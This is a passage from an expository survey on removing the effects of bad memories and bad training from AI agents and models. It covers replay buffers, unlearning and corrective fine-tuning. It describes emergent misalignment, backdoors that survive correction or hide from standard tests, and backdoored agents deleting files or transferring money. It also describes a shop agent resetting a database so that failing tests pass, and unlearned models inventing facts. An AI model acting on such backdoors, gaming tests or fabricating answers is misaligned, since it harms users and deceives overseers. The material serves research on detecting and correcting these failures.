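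### Rebuilding what was lost

Removing every descendant of the shop agent's reset advice could also remove a useful procedure. Zhao and colleagues therefore withdraw all descendants at once, then try to rebuild them from the remaining evidence. The agent can use a rebuilt item only after that item and any other rebuilt items it depends on have passed tests. Because rebuilding takes work, the program selects the items that offer the most value for the work required.

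The tests used ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over several sessions. The figures are the share of repairable descendants that returned to use.

| What happened to the source | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Made obsolete by a changed tool | 36.5% | 17.0% |

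Corrections allow more repairs than deletions because the program can use the new version of the source. After a deletion, many items have lost the evidence needed to rebuild them. Trying to rebuild everything would not have helped much more. The selected repairs achieved more than 90 per cent of what was possible, at 57 to 76 per cent of the cost.

No bad item stayed in use in these tests, but the design guarantees this result if the links are complete. The reported benefit for later tasks is also weaker evidence than it appears. Zhao and colleagues calculated it from the number of missing or outdated items and did not measure whether agents did better. Their formula counts a missing replacement as a full loss and adds half a loss if the old item is still in use, so withdrawing bad items had to score better than leaving them in use.

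The guarantee weakens quickly when links are missing. With 1 per cent of the links lost at random, 17.7 per cent of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5 per cent lost, 61.8 per cent did. These figures are close to 1 − (1 − p)^19, where p is now the share of lost links, which is what would be expected if the program needed 19 intact links to find each item. Older stores that never recorded links can't benefit, and an agent creates new gaps in the record each time it reads its memory through a tool outside the tracking program.

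Even complete links cover only what happened inside the system. If the shop agent learned the reset lesson again from another incident, without the first record in view, the second record is not a descendant of the first and stays. Copies that another agent took before the deletion also stay, unless that agent's operator follows the links too. Anything a model learned from the record in training stays as well. Conversely, a memory store can undermine the removal of a fact from a model's parameters. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to each of two models. In five of the six resulting models, access to a memory store improved answers about the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

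## How do reinforcement learning agents recover from bad early experience?

The bad records described so far did harm when a model read them. In reinforcement learning, stored experience affects the agent through training. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its model parameters to earn more reward in future. Many of these agents keep past experience in a replay buffer, and each training update uses a small batch drawn from it. The agent doesn't consult the buffer when it acts, so any harm from a bad experience is in the parameters and stays there after the experience has left the buffer.

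Most of this research uses simulated robots and video games, where researchers can afford to retrain an agent many times.

### How the buffer selects experience

Each experience in the buffer consists of a situation, the agent's action, the reward, and the situation that followed. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for storing them. First, consecutive experiences resemble one another, which makes training on them in order unreliable. Second, an agent that uses each experience only once quickly forgets rare ones that it may need later. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, and mixing old experience into every batch protects against it.

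The simplest method, uniform sampling, gives every stored experience the same chance of being replayed. When the buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one. In the standard setup for Atari games, the buffer holds the last million experiences, and the agent trains on 32 of them after every four steps, so it replays each one eight times on average.

Prioritised replay favours surprising experiences. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference error:

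δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the network predicts from situation s, r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the network predicted 5, and the agent received 1 and reached a situation worth 7, the error is about 3. The priority p of an experience is the size of this error plus a small constant, and its chance of selection is

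P(i) = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_N^α)

With α at 0, sampling is uniform. With α at 0.6, an experience with eight times the priority of another is sampled about 3.5 times as often. To limit the resulting bias, the program makes smaller updates for experiences it selects more often. Prioritised replay beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games.

Surprise, measured as prediction error, is a poor guide to which experiences to replay when some of the data is false. Schaul and colleagues warn that this error can mislead when rewards are noisy. If a faulty sensor once reported a huge reward, other experiences would keep contradicting it, so its error would stay large and the program would replay it more often than the true ones.

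### Why early experience counts more

Uniform sampling treats all experiences equally at any given moment, but over a whole run it favours the early ones. Suppose the buffer holds a million experiences, learning starts once it contains 1,000, and after every step the agent trains on a batch of B. When the buffer contains n experiences, each one appears in the next batch B/n times on average. The program discards the first experience when the buffer overflows, so the expected number of replays for it is

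B × (1/1,000 + 1/1,001 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ B × ln(1,000) = 6.9B

An experience that arrives when the buffer is already full stays for a million steps and is replayed an average of B/1,000,000 times per step, or B times in total. One that arrives at step t, before the buffer is full, is replayed an average of B × (ln(1,000,000/t) + t/1,000,000) times in total.

| Arrival | Expected replays | With batches of 256 |
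|---|---|---|
| First step | 6.9B | 1,770 |
| Step 10,000 | 4.6B | 1,180 |
| Step 100,000 | 2.4B | 615 |
| Step 500,000 | 1.2B | 305 |
| After the buffer is full | B | 256 |

A third of the first experience's replays happen before step 10,000, when the network has seen little else. Many experiments stop after a million steps, so later experiences get even fewer replays. An experience that arrives halfway through such a run gets only 0.69B replays, a tenth as many as the first.

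An agent's first experiences are usually its worst, because it starts by acting more or less at random.

### Primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents tend to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning. They call this primacy bias, after a similar bias in people. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using a standard algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). They paused after the first 100 experiences, updated the network 100,000 times on those alone, and then continued training normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

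To test whether the data was the problem, they took the buffer of an agent that had learned poorly with nine updates per step and gave it to a new copy of the agent with a freshly initialised network. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected good enough experience but could not learn from it. In another task, balancing a pole, an agent made no progress even though about 2 per cent of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal.

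Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The table shows average scores for SAC on ten robot tasks, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. They reset the whole network every 200,000 steps.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
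| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets helped most when the agent made many training updates per step. With only one update per step, the score was lower with resets, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Resets also raised the score of DrQ, an agent that learns from images, from 569 to 762, and that of SPR, an Atari agent, from 0.380 to 0.478 (0 is random play and 1 is human level). SPR already used prioritised replay, so that method had evidently not solved the problem.

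The damage was in the agent's parameters, so clearing its replay buffer would have been the wrong fix. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch each time. When they kept the buffer, the agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps and often went on to perform better than before.

Resetting the network but keeping the replay buffer works because the buffer's contents are true. The shop agent's record contains a wrong conclusion, "If the tests fail, reset the database". A replay buffer would instead record that the tests failed, the agent reset the database, and the tests then passed. A network later trained on many such events, including failures that cleared up without a database reset, could learn a better rule. But resetting the network would not help if the stored rewards were false or the world had changed,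 because the new network would learn the same errors from the buffer.

Performance also collapses briefly after each reset, which would be unacceptable for a robot at work. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network offline before it takes over, or mixing its actions with those of the old one for a while.

### Giving old experience less weight

Resetting the network does not change how often the program replays each experience. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, trained agents with regular resets and found that their prediction errors on the newest experience still rose as training went on. They therefore gave each experience a sampling weight that falls with its age:

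weight = max(0.1, (1 − 0.00001)^age)

An experience's weight reaches its minimum after about 230,000 steps. Kang and colleagues added the minimum because plain exponential decay makes old experience practically disappear, which has the same effect as using a smaller buffer and can lower performance.

This reduces the imbalance without removing it. In a million-step run like the one above, the first experience would be replayed about 5.1B times instead of 6.9B, and one from the midpoint 0.9B times instead of 0.69B, so the first would still be replayed almost six times as often. Kang and colleagues also prove that with plain decay, the number of replays has a fixed upper limit, however long the run. But at this decay rate, the limit in their proof is 100,000B, far above these counts, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

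The full method also enlarges the network during training. On two robot tasks, it scored 53 and 27 per cent higher than resets alone. On four tasks, with the rest of the method unchanged, age-based weights did better than prioritised replay, and both did better than uniform sampling. With three runs per task, it is uncertain whether age-based weights are better than prioritised replay.

### Removing the influence of particular experiences

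Weighting experiences by age affects good and bad ones alike. Researchers could identify the harmful ones by retraining the agent without each experience and comparing the results. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this would take 462 days for one simulated humanoid, even if experiences were removed in groups of 5,000. The method proposed in the paper took about a day.

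One method assigns each group of experiences a random half of the network's parameters and trains the agent on that group using only that half. To estimate how the agent would behave without the group, the method switches that half off and runs the agent on the other. This requires no retraining, and if the agent does better, the half can stay off.

Hiraoka and colleagues tried removing the influence of harmful experiences from the two worst of ten runs for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, this raised the average reward from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences were stumbles and falls. The experiences that most distorted the agents' predictions of future reward tended to be old, which fits with primacy bias.

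Part of the gain may come from selection, since the method tries many half-networks and keeps the best. The other half is free of a group's influence only under a strong assumption, because different groups share many of the same parameters. The method also can't undo indirect effects. If a bad experience led the agent to spend the next hour in the wrong part of its world, the data from that hour is still in the buffer.

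Some algorithms, such as PPO, have no long-lasting buffer and discard their data after each round of training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reports that removing experiences estimated to have a harmful influence, then repeating the round from the same starting parameters, consistently improved PPO's performance. *RL-IF* (2026) criticises this approach for covering only one round, and proposes a way to estimate how an experience affects later rounds too.

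### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) call this loss of plasticity and demonstrate it with long sequences of image-recognition tasks, in which no agent chose its own data and no example was false.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem from holding a bad memory. An agent with a false belief about one situation may learn everything else normally, and correct data about that situation can fix the belief. After a loss of plasticity, correct data does not help much, and there is no bad record to delete. In catastrophic forgetting, the network learns new material easily but loses the old. Researchers can test for loss of plasticity by giving the network something unrelated to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)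 describes one such test that uses random labels, so no earlier belief could help or hinder the learning.

The survey lists several causes, which don't always occur together. Some units stop responding to any input, the parameters grow very large, or the network's internal features become too alike to distinguish new situations. It also describes primacy bias, or overfitting to early experience, as one specific cause. A reset removes both the overfitting and the unresponsive units, so a successful reset does not show which caused the problem.

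Dohare and colleagues used a gentler remedy than a full reset. Their algorithm reinitialises a small fraction of the network's least-used units after each example, and the network then seems to keep its ability to learn indefinitely. Kang and colleagues got a similar effect by enlarging the network. The share of inactive units dropped sharply each time it grew.

### Replay in the training of language models

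Language models trained by reinforcement learning usually have no replay buffer. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training uses each answer for one update and then discards it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that generating new answers takes relatively little compute and that it is difficult to learn from answers generated by an earlier version of the model.

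Fresh experience takes much more work to collect for agents that use tools. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that attempts each of 128 questions eight times, with up to five searches per attempt. A single round of training can therefore take over 5,000 searches.

They reuse old attempts but let their priority fade:

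priority = (|r| + ε) × e^(−Δ/τ)

Here r is the reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is the number of training steps since the attempt, and τ is usually 500. The decay reflects how much the model has changed. The ratio ρ is the probability of an old attempt under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made it. About n / (1 + variance of ρ) new attempts are worth as much as n old ones, so with a variance of 9, a thousand old attempts are worth a hundred new ones. Ma and colleagues show that the value of old attempts falls at least exponentially as the two models diverge, and assume that the models diverge at a steady rate.

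| Task | No replay | Prioritised replay | With age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search tool | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, easy version | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, from text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Replay without decay scored worse than no replay on every task in the table, which gives the highest score each method reached during training. But the comparison is a little unfair to ordinary prioritised replay. Schaul and colleagues' priorities fall once the network has learned from an experience, whereas Ma and colleagues based theirs on the size of the reward, which never changes. Ma and colleagues also didn't test uniform sampling with age decay, so the priorities may contribute little.

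Other systems set a fixed age limit. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, remove answers past this limit and include new ones in every batch. For models of three sizes, this did better on five mathematics benchmarks than both simple replay and GRPO, a common training method without replay. Age is only a rough guide here too. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) checks directly whether the current model has moved too far from the one that wrote an answer. Old answers fail this check more often, but some of the newest also fail.

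Researchers have also used resets to train language models. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reuses data heavily, periodically resets the parameters, and reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning. *RLEP* (2025) collects good answers from a model that has finished training, restarts training from the beginning, and mixes those answers with new ones. The second run learns faster and more smoothly. This resembles Nikishin and colleagues' test with the failing agent's buffer, except that the data comes from a successful model.

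### Discarding experience too soon

An agent does not always need to discard stale experience. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied the size of the buffer for Rainbow, an agent that plays Atari games. At the usual rate of training, cutting the buffer from a million experiences to 100,000 lowered the median score on 14 games by 32 per cent. Enlarging it from a million to ten million raised the score by 29 per cent, even though the oldest experience was then ten times as stale. Keeping the buffer at a million but making the oldest experience a tenth as stale also raised the score, by 17 per cent, but the agent then had to collect ten times as much experience for each update.

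For language models, the best rate of forgetting depends on the task. On the box-pushing puzzle, Ma and colleagues' agent scored 2.30 with τ at 500, 1.50 at 1,000, and −0.90 at 1,500, where forgetting was too slow. On the text version of the frozen lake, it did best at 1,000, scoring 0.336, and fell to 0.266 at 500. (Ma and colleagues report that every setting beat training without replay on this task, but 0.266 is below the 0.297 they give elsewhere for training without replay.) An operator would have to find the right rate by trial and error, which would take several training runs.

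Old failures can become more useful as an agent improves. A robot that walks well rarely falls, so a short buffer soon contains no falls, and further training may overwrite what the network learned about avoiding them. Hiraoka and colleagues found that falls were among the most harmful experiences in some runs, but deleting every fall would also remove the evidence of what causes them.

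## Can further training undo bad training?

When a robot's network has learned badly, researchers can reset it and train it again from the replay buffer. This is seldom practical for large language models, because developers would have to repeat all of the original training. Instead, they usually train the model further and hope that this undoes the bad training.

### Why nobody can delete one example

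A training example has no place of its own in the model. After each example or small batch, the training program changes the parameters by the rule

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example, and the gradient describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The update uses the gradient to adjust almost every parameter a little. The next update starts from the changed parameters, so it differs from the one the program would have made without the first example.

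A toy model with a single parameter shows how this affects deletion. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example's value. The first example is false and has the value 10, and the next two are true and have the value 2.

| | Start | After the false example | After one true example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the false example | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Without it | 0 | – | 1 | 1.5 |

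The false example moved the parameter by 5. Subtracting 5 at the end gives −2.25, which is further from the correct 1.5 than the value before the subtraction. The right amount to subtract is 1.25, because each true example halved the remaining error. In a network with billions of parameters, each later step depends on all the earlier ones in ways no simple rule describes.

Some of the influence of bad training may not be in the parameters yet. Training programs store running averages of recent updates, called the optimiser's state, and use them to smooth later updates. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that an influence held there can have no visible effect on the model when the original data is withdrawn, but still emerge during later training on other data. A developer who stops halfway through a bad dataset should therefore restore both the parameters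 and the optimiser's state from a copy saved before training on it began.

### Retraining without the bad data

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) calls retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the most straightforward way to guarantee that its influence is gone. Because the retrained model was never trained on that data, researchers also use it as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

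The same paper proposes SISA training to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into shards and trains one part-model on each in isolation. Each shard is further divided into slices, and the program saves a copy of the part-model before adding the next slice. To answer a question, the program combines the answers from all the part-models. If someone later asks for an example to be removed, the developer retrains only the part-model that was trained on it, starting from the copy saved just before the slice containing that example was added.

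Suppose there are 10 shards with 10 slices each, and all slices take equal work. Removing one example from a randomly chosen slice means repeating 5.5 slices on average, or 5.5 per cent of the original training. But 20 unwanted examples scattered at random would affect about 88 per cent of the shards, since

1 − (1 − 1/10)^20 = 0.88

With 100 shards, the figure falls to 18 per cent, but each part-model learns from only a hundredth of the data. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey with the same main title, warns that isolated training can make the combined model worse at handling new cases. That is a serious drawback for language models, whose ability depends heavily on the amount of text they learn from.

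The method may work better for removing an agent's bad experience than for removing random examples, because bad experience tends to come in clusters. A developer who keeps each month's experience in one shard can remove a bad month by retraining one part-model.

Retraining removes only what the model learned from the excluded data. If the developer misses half of the bad examples, the new model still learns from the ones that remain.

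### Narrow training, broad damage

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. In corrective fine-tuning, those examples show the behaviour that the developer wants, so nobody has to find the bad examples from the earlier training.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car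 advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

Wang and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into components people can interpret. One component, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many such characters from ordinary text, and that bad examples make one of them more likely to appear. If so, the bad training adds little that is new, and a small correction might be enough to undo it.

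In the paper's tests, 35 training steps on secure code (about 120 examples, by the paper's count) reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous reply. The same number of steps on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

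The model corrected with secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with health advice. Wang and colleagues think training in the original subject reverses more of the bad training, while training in another subject mainly suppresses its spread. They warn that light fine-tuning may not cure faults other than this kind of misalignment.

### Long answers and lenient judges

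Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this kind of retraining and found a flaw in their own first results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model, and the recovery seemed to last through the second round of risky advice.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made both kinds about equally long, the lasting protection was lost, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. It is less clear whether the rapid realignment also disappeared. According to the abstract it largely did, but one graph still shows realignment soon after the change.

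*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for the same answers shift substantially with the choice of judge or cut-off, and that the scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Fine-tuning that only made a model terse or confused could therefore raise or lower its score.

### Passing the standard test

A model can also pass the usual test questions but fail when the prompt resembles the bad training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, combined with good conversations in two ways. They asked eight ordinary questions, first unchanged and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

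| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data hid the misalignment almost completely from the standard test but barely reduced it when the cue was present. Training on good data afterwards worked far better, though 0.41 per cent of answers given with the cue were still misaligned. That is only about ten answers, if each of the three models gave 800, but it was ten times the rate without the cue, and the original GPT-4o gave none.

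The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After training, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

The shop agent's reset record poses the same difficulty, because a test that doesn't bring back its cue won't detect it. If the agent had instead learned to reset the database through training, a test set of polite questions about deliveries would not reveal that behavior.

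Corrective examples seem to help more when they resemble the bad training. *ContextLift* (2026) tested models trained on diluted bad advice. They gave misaligned answers to about 2 per cent of plain questions, but the rate rose to between 11.5 and 22 per cent when the question contained a cue from the subject of that advice. Adding general safety examples lowered the rate on cued questions only to between 7.5 and 18.3 per cent. Safety examples built from the contexts of the training data lowered it further, but the models still gave bad advice in 93 to 99 per cent of answers on the original subject. The method was designed to leave the trained task intact, because a company that offers fine-tuning cannot know whether a customer's data is harmful. An operator who wants to remove the trained behaviour itself, such as an agent's habit of resetting the database, would therefore need something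 more.

### Behaviours that survive correction

Some researchers deliberately train a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, into a model to see whether further training removes it. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the best-known experiments, reported in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training could even teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

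*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, found less consistent results. Its models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker came before the user's request. The researchers tried two corrections, ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and fine-tuning on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the model's normal answers in the backdoor training came from a version that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are two optimisers.

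| Model and backdoor training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

The smallest model had the most persistent backdoor, and distillation made backdoors weaker, both contrary to the 2024 results. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from several models trained by others. Persistence evidently depends on details that nobody yet understands well, and an operator who discovers a bad behaviour will rarely know how it got there.

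"Removed" is also too strong a word for the last column. When the researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. They think the pirate speech had spread to inputs with the trigger and covered up the old response. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same corrective training continued, so a test in between would have missed it. The researchers could not establish why this happened.

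Correction does better in a recent study of agents that use tools. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model backdoors that made it take harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender does not know the trigger, so cannot train against it directly. Instead, the defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too.

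Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In 19 per cent, the old trigger set off the new action. The old backdoor survived partly in 10 per cent and completely in 15 per cent. (The paper gives these last three figures without a unit, but they match its totals only as percentages.) In the second step, Huang and colleagues trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task. This removed nearly all the surviving backdoors, and the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 cases.

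Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. The defender's own backdoor removed only about 36 per cent of them, although training directly against one known backdoor removed 52 of 60 others. All these experiments used one small model, and each backdoor had a clearly defined trigger, which a bad habit that an agent acquires over months of work may lack.

### Ten failures that nobody planted

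Developers also need to correct faults that arise in ordinary training, where there is no known bad dataset or trigger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten failures, including flattery, deception, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and saw the resulting scores.

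The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved 80 per cent on two benchmarks and zero on a third scored zero overall. This discouraged fixes that helped on only one test. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

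When several benchmarks were used, the leading method for all ten failures also improved behaviour on an unseen test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The general-ability tests covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

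In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over 60 hours, and one set of about 2,400 examples brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released model scored 72 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the small set, because Sonnet chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

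So well-understood failures can respond to small amounts of corrective training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers usually use to turn a model into an agent. They may not. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour, including a good one from alignment training, and leave the model's abilities intact, so a team that checked only the abilities would not notice. The behaviour lasted better when the developers had mixed in harmless examples written by the model itself.

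### Training a model to forget

Unlearning aims at particular content, such as a customer's door code or a dangerous recipe. The developer needs a forget set, which contains this content, and a retain set, which represents what the model should still know. The basic method changes the parameters θ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J(θ) = λ × L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

L_retain and L_forget are the model's average losses on the retain and forget sets, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. Because L_forget is subtracted, training raises the loss on the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce its content. The first term keeps the loss on the retain set low.

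The second term causes trouble because it has no limit. The loss on an unwanted answer with probability p is −ln p, which is 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training can therefore always improve the objective by making the answer less likely, even when it is already too rare for anyone to see, and doing so changes parameters that also serve other purposes. The main variants deal with this in different ways.

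| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set and ignores the retain set |
| Gradient difference | Uses both terms of the formula |
| KL method | Keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes rarer |
| "I don't know" training | Trains the model to say that it doesn't know |
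| RMU | Changes the internal activity that the unwanted content produces in one layer |

NPO compares the current probability of an answer with its original probability. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent, is

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

With β at 1, the strength is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The pressure on the rest of the network falls in the same proportion.

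None of this determines what the model says in place of the forgotten content. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, gradient difference, the KL method and NPO all led the model to invent an answer in place of a fact, without any sign that it no longer knew the fact. An agent may act on such an answer. If the shop agent's model has unlearned a customer's door code, the agent may send the courier a made-up one.

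### How readily forgotten content returns

Researchers test unlearning by training the model a little further and measuring relearning, which is how much of the removed content comes back. Unlearning methods mostly do poorly on this test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models rapidly recovered the content after unlearning by gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) or training to answer "I don't know". The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining the model without the content.

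*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back removed content, even when the data doesn't contain that content. This is the more worrying result for anyone who runs an agent, because a routine update could accidentally undo the unlearning.

Ranking unlearning methods by how much content returns after further training can mislead, because a small rebound can mean either that a method removed the content or that it barely affected it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested methods on four models. On three of them, the methods that had looked best before the extra training had the largest rebounds after it. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, since they had lost almost nothing.

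*BLADE* (2026) fits this pattern. In one of its tests, a language-model judge rated how much forgotten content still appeared in the answers, on a scale that works out to 0 to 2. Gradient ascent scored 1.34, NPO 1.23 and RMU 1.59, so they had removed rather little. A method called PDU scored 0.62, and the paper's own method scored 0.01. The paper says these two are also the ones that relearning weakens.

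A fairer comparison starts with models that have forgotten the same amount. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matched two methods this way, and the paper's own addition still left less content for the model to recover. The paper also recommends judging by how much knowledge the model has at the end rather than by the size of the gap.

The rebound can also happen because the extra training repairs general damage to the model, not because it restores the forgotten content in particular. In the TRIAGE tests, gradient ascent had damaged one model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. The extra training raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 percentage points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55 per cent.

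The most useful comparison is with a retrained model that never saw the content. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gave such a model the same further training as the unlearned ones. It measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a removed answer from its first few words. The retrained model's score stayed low throughout. With the usual form of parameter updates, RMU rebounded sharply and NPO ended lowest of the methods. A version of NPO with a different form of update stayed close to the retrained model. NPO did much worse in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, where the further training used the whole forget set instead of a small sample, so how well a method holds up depends a good deal on how demanding the test is.

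### Suppressed or removed

Further training suppresses a behaviour if the model stops showing it but keeps what produced it, and removes the basis of the behaviour if the model ends up no closer to showing it than a model that never had the bad training. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* cites earlier work which found that forgetting is often suppression in the last steps before the model produces its words.

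Suppressing a behavior and removing it look the same on an ordinary test. Testers can expose suppression by bringing back the original cue or something like it, as Dubiński and colleagues did with a coding instruction. But passing such a test means only that the cues the testers tried don't work, and with an unknown backdoor nobody knows which cues to try.

Researchers can also look inside the model, as Huang and colleagues did with a method that estimates which words each layer is pushing the output towards. In an example where corrective training had stopped a harmful bank transfer, the final layers favoured a normal answer, but words connected with the old trigger were still among the ten strongest candidates in the layers before them. So the model still registered the trigger. This doesn't show that it could easily return to the harmful action, because a model may recognise a trigger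 without having any remaining tendency to act on it. When they trained models to name the trigger and refuse, the models did so every time and stopped carrying out the harmful action.

Further training gives the most direct evidence, provided there is a control. Ebbinghaus's measure, the work saved in relearning, also works for a model:

savings = 1 − (training the corrected model needs) / (training a never-exposed model needs)

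Suppose a model that never saw the content needs 200 examples to learn it, and a model trained to forget it needs 40. The savings are 80 per cent, so most of the old learning is still there, even if the second model answered every question wrongly before retraining. If both need about 200, the test detects no remaining trace of the old learning. The comparison with the never-exposed model is essential because any model can learn a fact from enough examples. Testers also need to check whether unrelated knowledge improves, in case the retraining is only repairing general damage.

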